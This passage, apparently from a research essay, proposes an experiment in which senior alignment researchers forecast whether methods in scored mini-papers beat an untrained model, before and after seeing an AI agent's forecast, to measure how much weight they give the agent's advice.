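The frozen mini-papers would make a direct test fairly easy. An experimenter could show senior researchers a sample, ask how likely each method is to beat the untrained model, then show them an agent's forecast and ask again. Since the scores already exist, the experimenter could calculate the weight the researchers put on the agent's advice and the weight that would have been best. The researchers would learn how often they and the agent were right. The results would apply directly only to research that comes with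 a score, but they would come from alignment researchers working on alignment problems.
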